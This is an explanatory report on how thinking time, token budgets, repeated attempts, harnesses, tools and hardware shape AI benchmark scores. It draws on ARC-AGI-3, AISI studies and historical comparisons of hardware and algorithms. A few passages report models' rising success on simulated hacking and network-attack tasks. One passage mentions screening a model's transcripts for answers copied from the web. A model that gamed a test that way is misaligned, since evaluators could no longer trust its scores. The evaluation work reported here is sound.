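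Opus 5's results also show how little thinking time can matter near the top of a test. It scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both the "High" and "Max" effort settings. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, moving from High to Max raised its score from 88.3% to 90.4%. Models that start lower have more to gain. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that o3 scored 68.6% at low effort and 77.6% at medium on 480 simpler puzzles of the same kind, leaving out one task. In longer professional work, OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6 on Agents' Last Exam and implies a score of 51.9 at medium effort.

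An effort setting is not quite a compute budget, because the model still decides how much to write and when to stop. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) provides a striking example. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, GPT-6 Astra produced these results:

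| Reasoning effort | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 |

The setting with the best score also cost the least to run, probably because Astra wandered less in the games when it thought more before each move, and so took fewer steps in all. Scores didn't rise consistently with effort, as low effort did worse than none. A second harness, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long histories, raised the score to between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. On this test, the software around the model affected the score more than the amount of thinking did.

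### Scores at larger token budgets

Researchers can control compute more directly by setting a limit on tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this on a large scale in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than most published tests allow, using the same simple harness throughout. When the context window filled up, the model summarised its earlier work and carried on, and it could submit an answer up to 999 times. In half the runs the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it was told only that the answer had been saved.

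The table gives the average gain from the top of the usual budget range to the limit of the experiment. The last column gives that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Test | Usual budget → larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
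| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain was very small, but its budget grew by only 37%. All six models were still improving at the limit. The estimates are rough, however. The FrontierMath gain rests on only 12 problems and varied among models by almost as much as its average. A run also counted as successful if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced the right answer with a wrong one.

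Tests of hacking skill show some of the steadiest gains. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10.

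A score that behaves this way rises with the logarithm of compute:

S(C) = a + b log₁₀ C

Here S is the success rate, C the compute budget, *a* a constant, and *b* the gain from a tenfold increase in C. If *b* is 10 points, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens adds 10 points, and the next 10 points take another 90 million tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) offers an explanation for this shape. Across 289 software and hacking tasks, the fewest tokens that any tested model needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A larger budget therefore lets a model complete longer tasks. If a test has as many tasks needing 1 to 10 million tokens as tasks needing 10 to 100 million, each tenfold increase in budget adds the same number of completed tasks, and the curve is logarithmic. A test with a different mix of tasks would give a different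 curve for the same model, so *b* depends partly on which tasks the test's designers chose.

The same gains look larger when measured by task length. AISI estimates each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes four times out of five. For one recent model, a twentyfold increase in budget, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the horizon on hacking tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the current frontier, the same increase lengthened it sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14. If the relationship follows a power law between those points, each doubling of tokens lengthens the horizon by a little over half, which is less than proportional but much less discouraging than the percentage scores.

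Older models gained much less from the same budgets. Many models from before November 2025 soon lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. Training a model to work for longer therefore increases how much it can later gain from more hardware. In a separate study of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59%. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Eighteen months of new models improved performance far more than a tenfold increase in budget did, though larger training runs may account for part of that progress.

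Token totals measure computation only approximately. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of four commercial agents with 100 million tokens each per task, counts new input and output as well as input that the model has already processed and stored. Reusing stored input takes much less computation than processing it again. *When Agents Slow Down* argues that, over a long run, the total with stored input grows in proportion to the total without it, because the context window limits how much stored text each step can include. This makes the totals good enough for comparing one agent's budgets, but the model writes fewer than 50 million tokens in a 50-million-token run.

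### Many attempts at one problem

Instead of letting one copy think for longer, a user can start several copies on the same problem. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a probability p = 5% of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The chance is 40% with 10 attempts, 92% with 50, and more than 99% with 100, so the first 20 attempts add far more than the last 50. For a small p, an even chance of success takes about 0.7/p attempts, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries needs about 700.

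The formula gives the chance that at least one answer is correct, but a person or a program still has to find it. If a user picks one of the 20 answers at random, the chance of picking a correct one is still 5%. There is a reliable way to check a mathematical proof written in a form that a computer can verify, or a program with a thorough set of tests, but not a business plan.

Whether the attempts are independent matters just as much. Suppose a model's average success rate on a set of problems is 5%. That single-attempt score doesn't show how the model's chances vary between problems, which affects how much extra attempts help. If it has a 5% chance on each problem, 20 attempts will solve 64% of them. If it has a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, 20 attempts will solve 44%. If it always solves one problem in 20 and always fails the others, extra attempts add nothing.

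Jones noticed that Hex resembles this kind of repeated guessing. Suppose two players draw random numbers, one draws twice as many as the other, and the highest number wins. The player who draws more has two-thirds of all the numbers, and so a two-thirds chance of having the highest, which is about how often a Hex player with twice the compute wins. Jones thought that each player might in effect be choosing from a pool of strategies, but regarded the match as a coincidence until other games showed it.

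### One fast machine or ten ordinary ones

A user with a machine ten times as fast can get the same answer in a tenth of the time, or wait as long as before and let the model write ten times as many tokens. The extra tokens might add 12 points on a test like FrontierMath and next to nothing on one like HealthBench, depending on how steeply scores on the test rise with the number of tokens.

Ten ordinary machines can make ten attempts at a task in the time one machine takes to make one, but they can't speed up a single chain of reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues in effect compared ten ordinary machines with one machine ten times as fast when they divided a fixed number of tokens in different ways. One run with the whole budget corresponds to the faster machine, and ten runs with a tenth of the budget each correspond to the ten ordinary machines, ignoring time spent waiting for tools. The table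 gives success rates at the largest budgets, counting a set of ten runs as successful if any of them succeeded.

| Test | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |

The ten short runs did better on every test, but the advantage was large only on the two question-and-answer tests, and it disappeared at smaller budgets. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short runs overtook one long run only when the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens, because runs that are too short make no progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, they overtook it at about 219,000 tokens. Three of the newest models did better on FrontierMath with one long run, which suggests that later training has made long chains of reasoning more productive.

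These figures overstate how well the ten ordinary machines would do, because they are calculated as if a perfect checker picked out the successful run. A single machine ten times as fast could also make the ten short attempts one after another and still meet the deadline, or it could use the time for one long attempt, which the ten parallel machines cannot do.

### Where the curves flatten

Plateaus are common in these experiments. ARC Prize notes that a single model's score typically levels off as its reasoning time grows, and MIRI found plateaus in models from every release period it examined. AISI found none in its study of simulated network attacks at up to 100 million tokens. But when McFadyen and colleagues examined the 32-step attack with a partly different set of models, two of the five levelled off within that budget. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, levelled off at a low score, and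 Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, at a high score that left less room to improve.

A missing or unreliable checker is one reason for a plateau. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro the gains were closer, at 16.0 and 12.7 points, perhaps because a model can run code to see whether it works.

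A checker that makes occasional mistakes can also limit how much repeated attempts help. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Of every 1,000 answers, it will accept 50 right ones and about 48 wrong ones. An accepted answer then has only a 51% chance of being correct, and more attempts don't improve those odds. Without a checker, users can take the most common answer. If attempts at a yes-or-no question are independent and each has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote among 21 attempts raises accuracy to about 83%. If each has only a 40% chance, the vote lowers accuracy to about 17%.

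Errors also tend to repeat, because every copy has the same weights. On Humanity's Last Exam, a single run with the usual 64,000 tokens solves about 30% of the questions, judging by the gains that McFadyen and colleagues report. By the simple formula, which assumes that all questions are equally hard and all attempts are independent, ten such runs would solve 97%. Ten runs together solved only 61%, even with several times as many tokens per run. The models had a good chance on some questions and almost none on others, so extra attempts mostly solved the same questions again.

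Within a single run, a model can start repeating itself and stop making progress long before it runs out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a separate model judged that three answers in a row were essentially the same. Without feedback, this rule ended between 92% and 100% of the runs on every test except TerminalBench. A larger token allowance would not have helped those runs unless something had pushed the model towards a different approach. Models sometimes revised a good answer into a worse one, and on HealthBench they did so often.

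AISI and Irregular expressed the resulting waste as cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. When each attempt has a tiny token budget, hardly any succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already made a fatal mistake or are following a hopeless approach. Once the cost starts to rise, it is cheaper to stop and start a new attempt.

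It is harder to tell from a curve whether a model lacks knowledge. All six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues give limited medical knowledge, the grading and the harness as possible reasons. But the rise from 50% to 78% with ten fresh attempts suggests that models often had the knowledge for an acceptable answer and failed to use it on a given try. DeepSeek's V4-Flash is a clearer case of missing knowledge, because extra thinking made up for its smaller size on reasoning tasks but not on knowledge tasks.

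## Experiments that widen a model's input and output

Extra thinking helps little when a model lacks a fact, but a search engine can supply the fact in seconds. Wider input and output can therefore help where more computation does not. A test that isolated this effect would change only the input or output channel, as the chess experiments changed only the speed. Developers seldom publish such tests. They usually add several tools at once, or train the model to use a tool before they test it.

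### Looking things up

When a language model searches the web, it writes a query. The harness sends the query to a search engine and puts the results in the model's context window. The search helps only if somebody has published the necessary fact, the query retrieves it, and the model picks it out from the rest of the page.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to the web page *Humanity's Last Exam*.

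In the second condition, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages and run code. The harness also condensed the model's context every 50,000 tokens so that it could work for up to 3 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues had found that a larger token budget alone raised six models' scores on the same exam by an average of 11.9 points. Working longer could therefore account for some or all of Mythos Preview's 7.9-point gain.

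The 7.9 points are also a net figure, because searching can correct some answers and introduce errors into others when a result is false or irrelevant. If the tools introduced no errors, they corrected 18% of the answers that were wrong without them. That share rises to 25% if they also made 5% of the right answers wrong.

A model with web search can also raise its score by finding the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions, had Claude Opus 4.6 check Mythos Preview's transcripts for signs of copied answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. ARC Prize keeps web search switched off in its own tests because a model's queries could leak private puzzles to the web.

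Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, has replaced the exam in its index with a refined version that has 1,000 questions, split evenly between knowledge and reasoning. Giving a model only search tools on the knowledge questions and only code tools on the reasoning questions would separate effects that the Mythos Preview scores combine.

### What a tool is worth in training compute

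Eight points on one test may represent a much bigger improvement than eight points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain* (CEG). Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with the tool. Then estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach the same score without the tool. The gain is

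CEG = C′ / C

If a model with a calculator matches a model that took five times as much compute to train and has no calculator, the CEG is 5. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and worked from scores in other papers. Those papers usually covered only a few sizes of model, so many of the estimates are lower bounds. These four concern wider input:

| System | What its developers added | Compute-equivalent gain |
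|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Calculator, search engine, question-answering system, translator and calendar | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; more than 7 on question answering; none on translation |
| WebGPT | Web browser | About 13 on questions that need long answers |
| RETRO | Database of text passages | 43 on one collection of text; 8 to 17 on a second; almost no benefit on two others |
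| GPT-3 with solved examples | Longer prompt | More than 26 on one group of language tests; about 2 on two other tests |

The first three results combine the effect of the added input or output with the effect of training, because the developers also trained the models to use what they had added. That training used only about 0.01% to 3.3% of the original compute, but it affected the results. WebGPT's developers recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people using a browser and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Using eight times as many demonstrations improved the answers more than moving from a model with 13 billion parameters to one with 175 billion. The estimate of 13 comes from this comparison, so it measures the benefit of extra browser training rather than of browser access.

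RETRO searches its database for passages similar to the text it is processing and uses them to predict the next token. On Wikitext103, a version with 172 million parameters predicted the text better than an ordinary model with 7.5 billion. On LAMBADA, another test, the database hardly helped. Retrieval can only improve a prediction when the database holds something relevant. Toolformer's translation result is more surprising, because the model had a translator and still showed no significant improvement.

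A tool with a CEG of 20 is not as useful as 20 times the training compute, because a larger training run usually improves a model on many kinds of task, while a calculator doesn't help with a question about history. The CEG may also change with model size, as the multiplier for algorithmic progress does. Davidson and colleagues did not know how the gains would scale, or how far the gains from different enhancements would add up.

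The estimates are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly a thirtieth of the compute used in the first training stage of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Newer models already know many of the facts that GPT-3 had to look up, which should make search less valuable, but they are also better at using what they find. Anthropic's two scores for Mythos Preview aren't enough to determine which effect is larger. Converting them into a CEG would also require scores for larger versions of the same model without tools.

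### More in the context window

In the experiment in the last row of the table, OpenAI's researchers changed only GPT-3's prompt, adding solved examples of a task and leaving the weights and software alone. On SuperGLUE, a group of language-understanding tests, the version with 6.7 billion parameters did better with examples than the version with 175 billion did without them. On two other tests, the examples helped only about as much as doubling the training compute. Small models hardly benefited. The longer prompts also meant that each answer took between 5 and 50 times as much compute.

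A bigger window helps in the same way when the extra material is a company's records or the earlier part of a long job. But it also gives the model more irrelevant material to ignore. Language models pick out relevant material through *attention*, in which each token assigns weights that add up to 1 to the tokens before it. Suppose one useful token gets 1,000 times as much weight as each irrelevant one. It gets half of the total weight when there are 1,000 irrelevant tokens, but only about 1% when there are 100,000.

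Models combine many such calculations and can learn to favour useful tokens more sharply, so the dilution does not impose a fixed limit. It could still reduce accuracy as the window fills, even though the necessary fact remains there. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that a fuller window "can slightly impair performance", but does not measure the effect separately.

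The amount of computation rises more predictably. In the standard design, ten times as many tokens require a hundred times as many comparisons. DeepSeek redesigned V4 to reduce this work.

### Sharper images and new senses

A model that takes images as input typically divides each image into small patches and represents each patch much as it represents a piece of text. More pixels can make small print legible or separate two objects that had blurred together. Doubling an image's width and height produces four times as many patches of the same size, and comparing every patch with every other takes 16 times as much computation.

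Higher resolution can also reduce how many pictures a model can remember. In OpenAI's experiments with the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model received each 64×64 picture as text, at about one token per cell. Each picture therefore took up about 4,100 tokens, and a context window of 175,000 tokens could hold about 42 of them. A 128×128 picture would take up four times as many tokens, so the same window could hold only ten.

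More detailed input helps a model only if the model can interpret it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. In one, the model had to look at a group of coffee mugs and count those in front that had no steam rising from them. In another, it had to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

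People found the example questions straightforward from the same pictures, so the pictures contained enough detail. The models may have failed to use that detail, or they may not have received it, because some systems shrink an image before the model processes it. Sending the same pictures to the same weights at two resolutions would test which explanation is right. If the errors remained at the higher resolution, a better camera would not help much.

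The same difficulty is greater when a model gains a new sense. An engineer can convert a thermal camera's readings into an ordinary picture, which an image model may be able to interpret straight away. A model could not interpret the camera's raw signal if it had never trained on such data. Adding a sensor is therefore a clean change only when something converts its readings into a form the model can already interpret.

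### ARC-AGI-3 and the memory of earlier reasoning

A harness can also widen or narrow a model's access to its own earlier work. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player receives one or more pictures in up to 16 colours at each turn. The player can then press a key, undo its last move or select a cell. The game does not advance until the player acts, so slow thinking uses up no turns.

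The scoring rewards players who learn a game in few moves. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the level's score is

(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above human efficiency. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

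In July, OpenAI looked into why its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had access to its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not to the plans behind those moves. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. As a result, Sol repeatedly had to work out the game again.

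OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning from one action to the next and used *compaction*, which condenses old material into a summary instead of deleting it. With these changes, Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness makes the same two changes. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, at the "max" reasoning setting, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at the "high" setting. The table compares the harnesses at the same setting.

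| Reasoning effort | Provider Adapter score | Gain over Standard, in points | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 61.5 | 53% |
| Low | 98.0% | 80.5 | 44% |
| Medium | 98.4% | 59.8 | 60% |
| High | 99.9% | 45.1 | 54% |
| Extra high | 98.4% | 39.1 | 51% |
| Max | 98.6% | 35.9 | 34% |

Astra's score with the Provider Adapter hardly depended on the effort setting, so keeping old reasoning seems to have made much of the new reasoning unnecessary. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same setting, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and ran about 3.7 times as fast overall. At the max setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

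ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter uses features that each company designed for its own models, so a difference between two scores could come from those features. The technology news site TNW, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, admits that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although those scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

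ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface, which is a judgement about what the test should measure. The second score may be a better guide to what Astra can do in ordinary use, and ARC Prize now publishes the two separately.

The gain has mixed causes. Astra's weights stayed the same and the games revealed nothing extra, but the harness changed, and compaction includes a method for deciding what to keep. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and with long conversations condensed, so the second harness restored conditions that Astra had learned to rely on. A model trained to put everything important in its visible notes might have lost less under the first harness and gained less from the second. Since both settings changed together, the scores don't show how much each contributed.

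For Astra, the gap may come more from removing a handicap than from adding an ability. Developers can remove a handicap only once, which matters when projecting such gains forward. Astra already scores so close to 100% in the Provider Adapter that a better memory could add almost nothing.

Other harnesses did more of the problem-solving. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had developed using a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that Opus 4.6 could read the pictures and use the controls well enough. The model lacked a strategy, and the harness's builders had supplied one that worked in only some games.

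Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, has a self-reported score of 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, against an official score of 30.16%. Scores on the public games are particularly easy to inflate, as ARC Prize showed by releasing a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves. A harness's score is weak evidence of general ability unless the harness succeeds on games its designers have never seen.

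The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that companies will build the most general ideas from outside harnesses into their own systems. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. An improvement that one comparison attributes to the harness can therefore be part of the model a year later.

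### Acting through code, computers and robots

Code execution widens both a model's output and its input. The model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the result returns to the context window. This helps most with work that needs thousands of exact steps, such as searching a maze or multiplying long numbers, because the model only has to get the program right once.

ARC Prize observed Astra writing and using its own tools in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs for combat and for predicting where patrols would move, and another to check its predictions against its observations. ARC Prize advises reading the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. Artificial Analysis now runs one of its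 science tests, CritPt, with a code tool, so that score also reflects both the model and the tool.

Giving a model control of a computer often makes an otherwise impossible task possible. For example, a model can't finish a video game without a way to press buttons, however well it understands the rules. OpenAI says people have used GPT-5.6 Sol to beat *Pokémon FireRed* from images alone, and *Slay the Spire* by operating a computer. It also calls GPT-6 Astra "the world's best computer use model", but that compares Astra with other models and doesn't measure how much computer control adds.

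Access alone can achieve very little. In 2023, researchers gave four early agents tasks such as finding a password in a computer's files and creating a Bitcoin wallet. Davidson and colleagues recount that the agents could generally find the password, but none created the wallet. How much access achieves depends heavily on the model. In AISI's simulated network attack, newer models got much further on the same token budget.

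Another 2023 experiment described by Davidson and colleagues extended the same idea to physical work by connecting several instances of GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, including a robot that handles liquids. Given a single instruction to make a substance such as ibuprofen, the system could search the web for a method, read the equipment's manuals and write code for the robot. It also wrote instructions for human helpers, interpreted the results and spotted errors in its own code. The system synthesised several substances.

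GPT-4 alone could have described a synthesis but not carried one out. No amount of training would let a model without equipment match that result, so the CEG isn't meaningful here. The experiment is also a mixed case, because it added both the robot and software to coordinate the instances. A system that works through physical equipment also has to wait for each reaction to finish.

### Human and machine channel rates

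*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how much information people use when they act. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

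Other activities give similar rates. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 arrangements. A record-holder who solved one blindfolded had studied it for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's figures range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects. The senses collect about a billion bits per second, roughly a hundred million times the rate of behaviour.

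The estimate depends on what counts as behaviour. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med’s Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

A language model that writes 100 tokens per second produces roughly 400 bits of English per second, assuming about four characters per token. That is 40 times the typist's rate. Reading can be much faster than writing because the machine can process many input tokens at once. V4-Pro needs about 10^11 FLOP per token, so a machine that completes 10^15 useful operations per second could read about 10,000 tokens, or 40,000 bits, per second. This is about a thousand times the human reading rate, though the estimate leaves out the extra computation needed to attend to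 earlier parts of a long text.

These rates count all the text, whereas Zheng and Meister count only differences that affect the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on connecting brains to computers, illustrates their criterion with typing, where the choice of key changes the text but the force of the press does not. Many differences in a model's reasoning likewise don't affect its answer. If a model writes 60,000 tokens in ten minutes to choose between four equally likely answers, the choice conveys two bits, or about 0.003 bits per second.

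More electrodes could record more of a person's brain activity, but *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* suggests that the person may not form decisions much faster. The ARC-AGI-3 games have a similar imbalance, because a full picture can carry up to 16,384 bits (4,096 cells with 16 possible colours each), while the choice of an action carries at most about 12. Doubling the picture's width and height would raise its maximum to 65,536 bits, but the player would still have to work out which of them mattered to its next move.

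## Past progress: how much came from hardware

In the history of AI, faster machines, better algorithms and larger data sets have mostly arrived together. Researchers therefore have to separate their effects afterwards to work out how much of the progress came from hardware.

### Dividing one gain between two causes

Suppose a program from 2001 takes 1,000 seconds to solve a problem on a computer from that year, and a program from 2020 takes one second on a computer from 2020. Running the old program on the new computer separates the speedup due to hardware from the speedup due to the program. If the old program takes 50 seconds on the new computer, the new hardware made the work 20 times faster, and the new program made it another 50 times faster.

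Koch and colleagues found roughly these factors in 2022 for mixed-integer linear programming, a kind of planning problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers, according to a review in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. For ordinary linear programming, the same hardware gain of 20 came with a software gain of only 9. Because the factors multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms:

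hardware's share = log(hardware gain) / log(total gain)

By this measure, hardware accounted for 43% of the progress on the first kind of problem and 58% on the second. Both figures exclude problems that the old programs couldn't solve at all, although solving many of these was the most significant advance.

The same review describes a 2020 experiment on SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two pairings solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better software helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

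A swap is harder to arrange for AI training, because few laboratories would spend a modern training budget on an abandoned design. Researchers usually estimate what the extra compute achieved and attribute the rest to algorithms, much as economists treat output growth that labour and machinery can't explain as a rise in productivity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the usual model as

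C = A · T

where T is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and C is capability, on a scale that would rise in proportion to T if algorithms stood still. If C grows 50-fold while T grows tenfold, A must have grown fivefold. But A then includes everything else the researchers left out, such as better data and mistakes in estimating T.

### Chess, Go and other older fields

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, applied this kind of subtraction to fields including game playing, physics simulation and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Hardware would then account for between half and two-thirds of the total.

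Grace's chess evidence shows how rough these figures are. The best programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. An older estimate held that a program could look one level deeper for every sixfold increase in speed, and that each level was worth 200 points. By that estimate, almost all the progress from 1978 to 1989 came from faster hardware rather than better software. She found this implausible, partly because a 2006 version of Rybka scored about 200 points less than a later version on equivalent hardware.

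A change of computers in 2008 left it unclear how much faster processors improve chess ratings. The Swedish association that ranks chess programs doubled the processor speed of its test machines, quadrupled the number of cores and moved to a 64-bit operating system. The average rating rose by 120 points. Grace subtracted the gains that other tests suggested for the cores and the operating system, and attributed the remaining 0 to 30 points to the doubled speed. Chess forums usually put the gain from doubling speed at 60 points. Both estimates could be right for different programs and starting speeds, since the gain from a doubling in the Stockfish experiments fell steeply as the machine got faster.

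Grace also attributed about half of the progress in Go and in selected physics simulations to hardware. The largest number anyone had factored into primes grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power rose ten-thousand-fold. She could not tell how much of the progress in factoring came from hardware.

SAT competitions give a cleaner measure of software progress because all the programs in a given contest ran on the same hardware. Performance improved by an average of 5% to 15% a year, but the rate varied widely between problems. Among randomly generated problems, the types that had taken less than a second to solve mostly became slower, while the hardest became much faster.

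Researchers also tend to write about algorithms that have improved a lot. Grace warned that the physics simulations and some of the optimisation problems had come to attention because they had improved a lot. A broader 2021 survey by Sherry and Thompson, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* also reviews, covered more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems with a million items, 30% to 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware, and many others had stagnated.

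How much hardware appears to help also depends on how researchers measure performance. Grace noted that repeatedly doubling a chess program's speed makes the number of positions it examines grow exponentially, while its Elo rating grows only linearly. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) gives a hypothetical example in which each doubling of hardware adds 20 IQ points. The last 20 points might be enough to solve scientific problems that thousands of researchers could not, even though the returns appear to diminish when measured in IQ points.

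### Language models from 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated the contribution of algorithms from more than 200 evaluations of language models. It began with a known relationship between a model's prediction error L, its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The error falls towards a floor, E, as N and D grow. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data (A is not the algorithmic quality in the earlier formula). The study assumed that each year of algorithmic progress multiplies the effective values of N and D by fixed amounts. For example, if a newer model predicts as well as an older one with four times as many parameters and the same data, algorithms have quadrupled the newer model's effective size.

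The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, this amounts to a 22,000-fold reduction. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares that with a ten-million-fold rise in raw compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 62% of the combined growth, which agrees with the original study's conclusion that compute contributed more than algorithms.

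This calculation assumes the same algorithmic multiplier at every scale. The researchers also tried versions in which the benefit of scale changed over time. These fitted the data nearly as well, so the researchers could not tell from the historical records whether the assumption was right.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested how much compute newer methods save by training small models with old and new methods. The researchers removed modern features one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most features saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings gave a predicted 21.7-fold gain over the older design, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped.

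One change behaved differently. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. Transformers, which replaced them, let each token draw directly on earlier ones. To reach an easy target for prediction error, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer. For a harder target it needed 29 times as much. The researchers extended these trends to the training runs of 2023 and obtained the following factors:

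| Change | Estimated saving in compute at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and they become more valuable as training runs grow. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. Better data, other small innovations or errors in the extrapolation might explain the gap.

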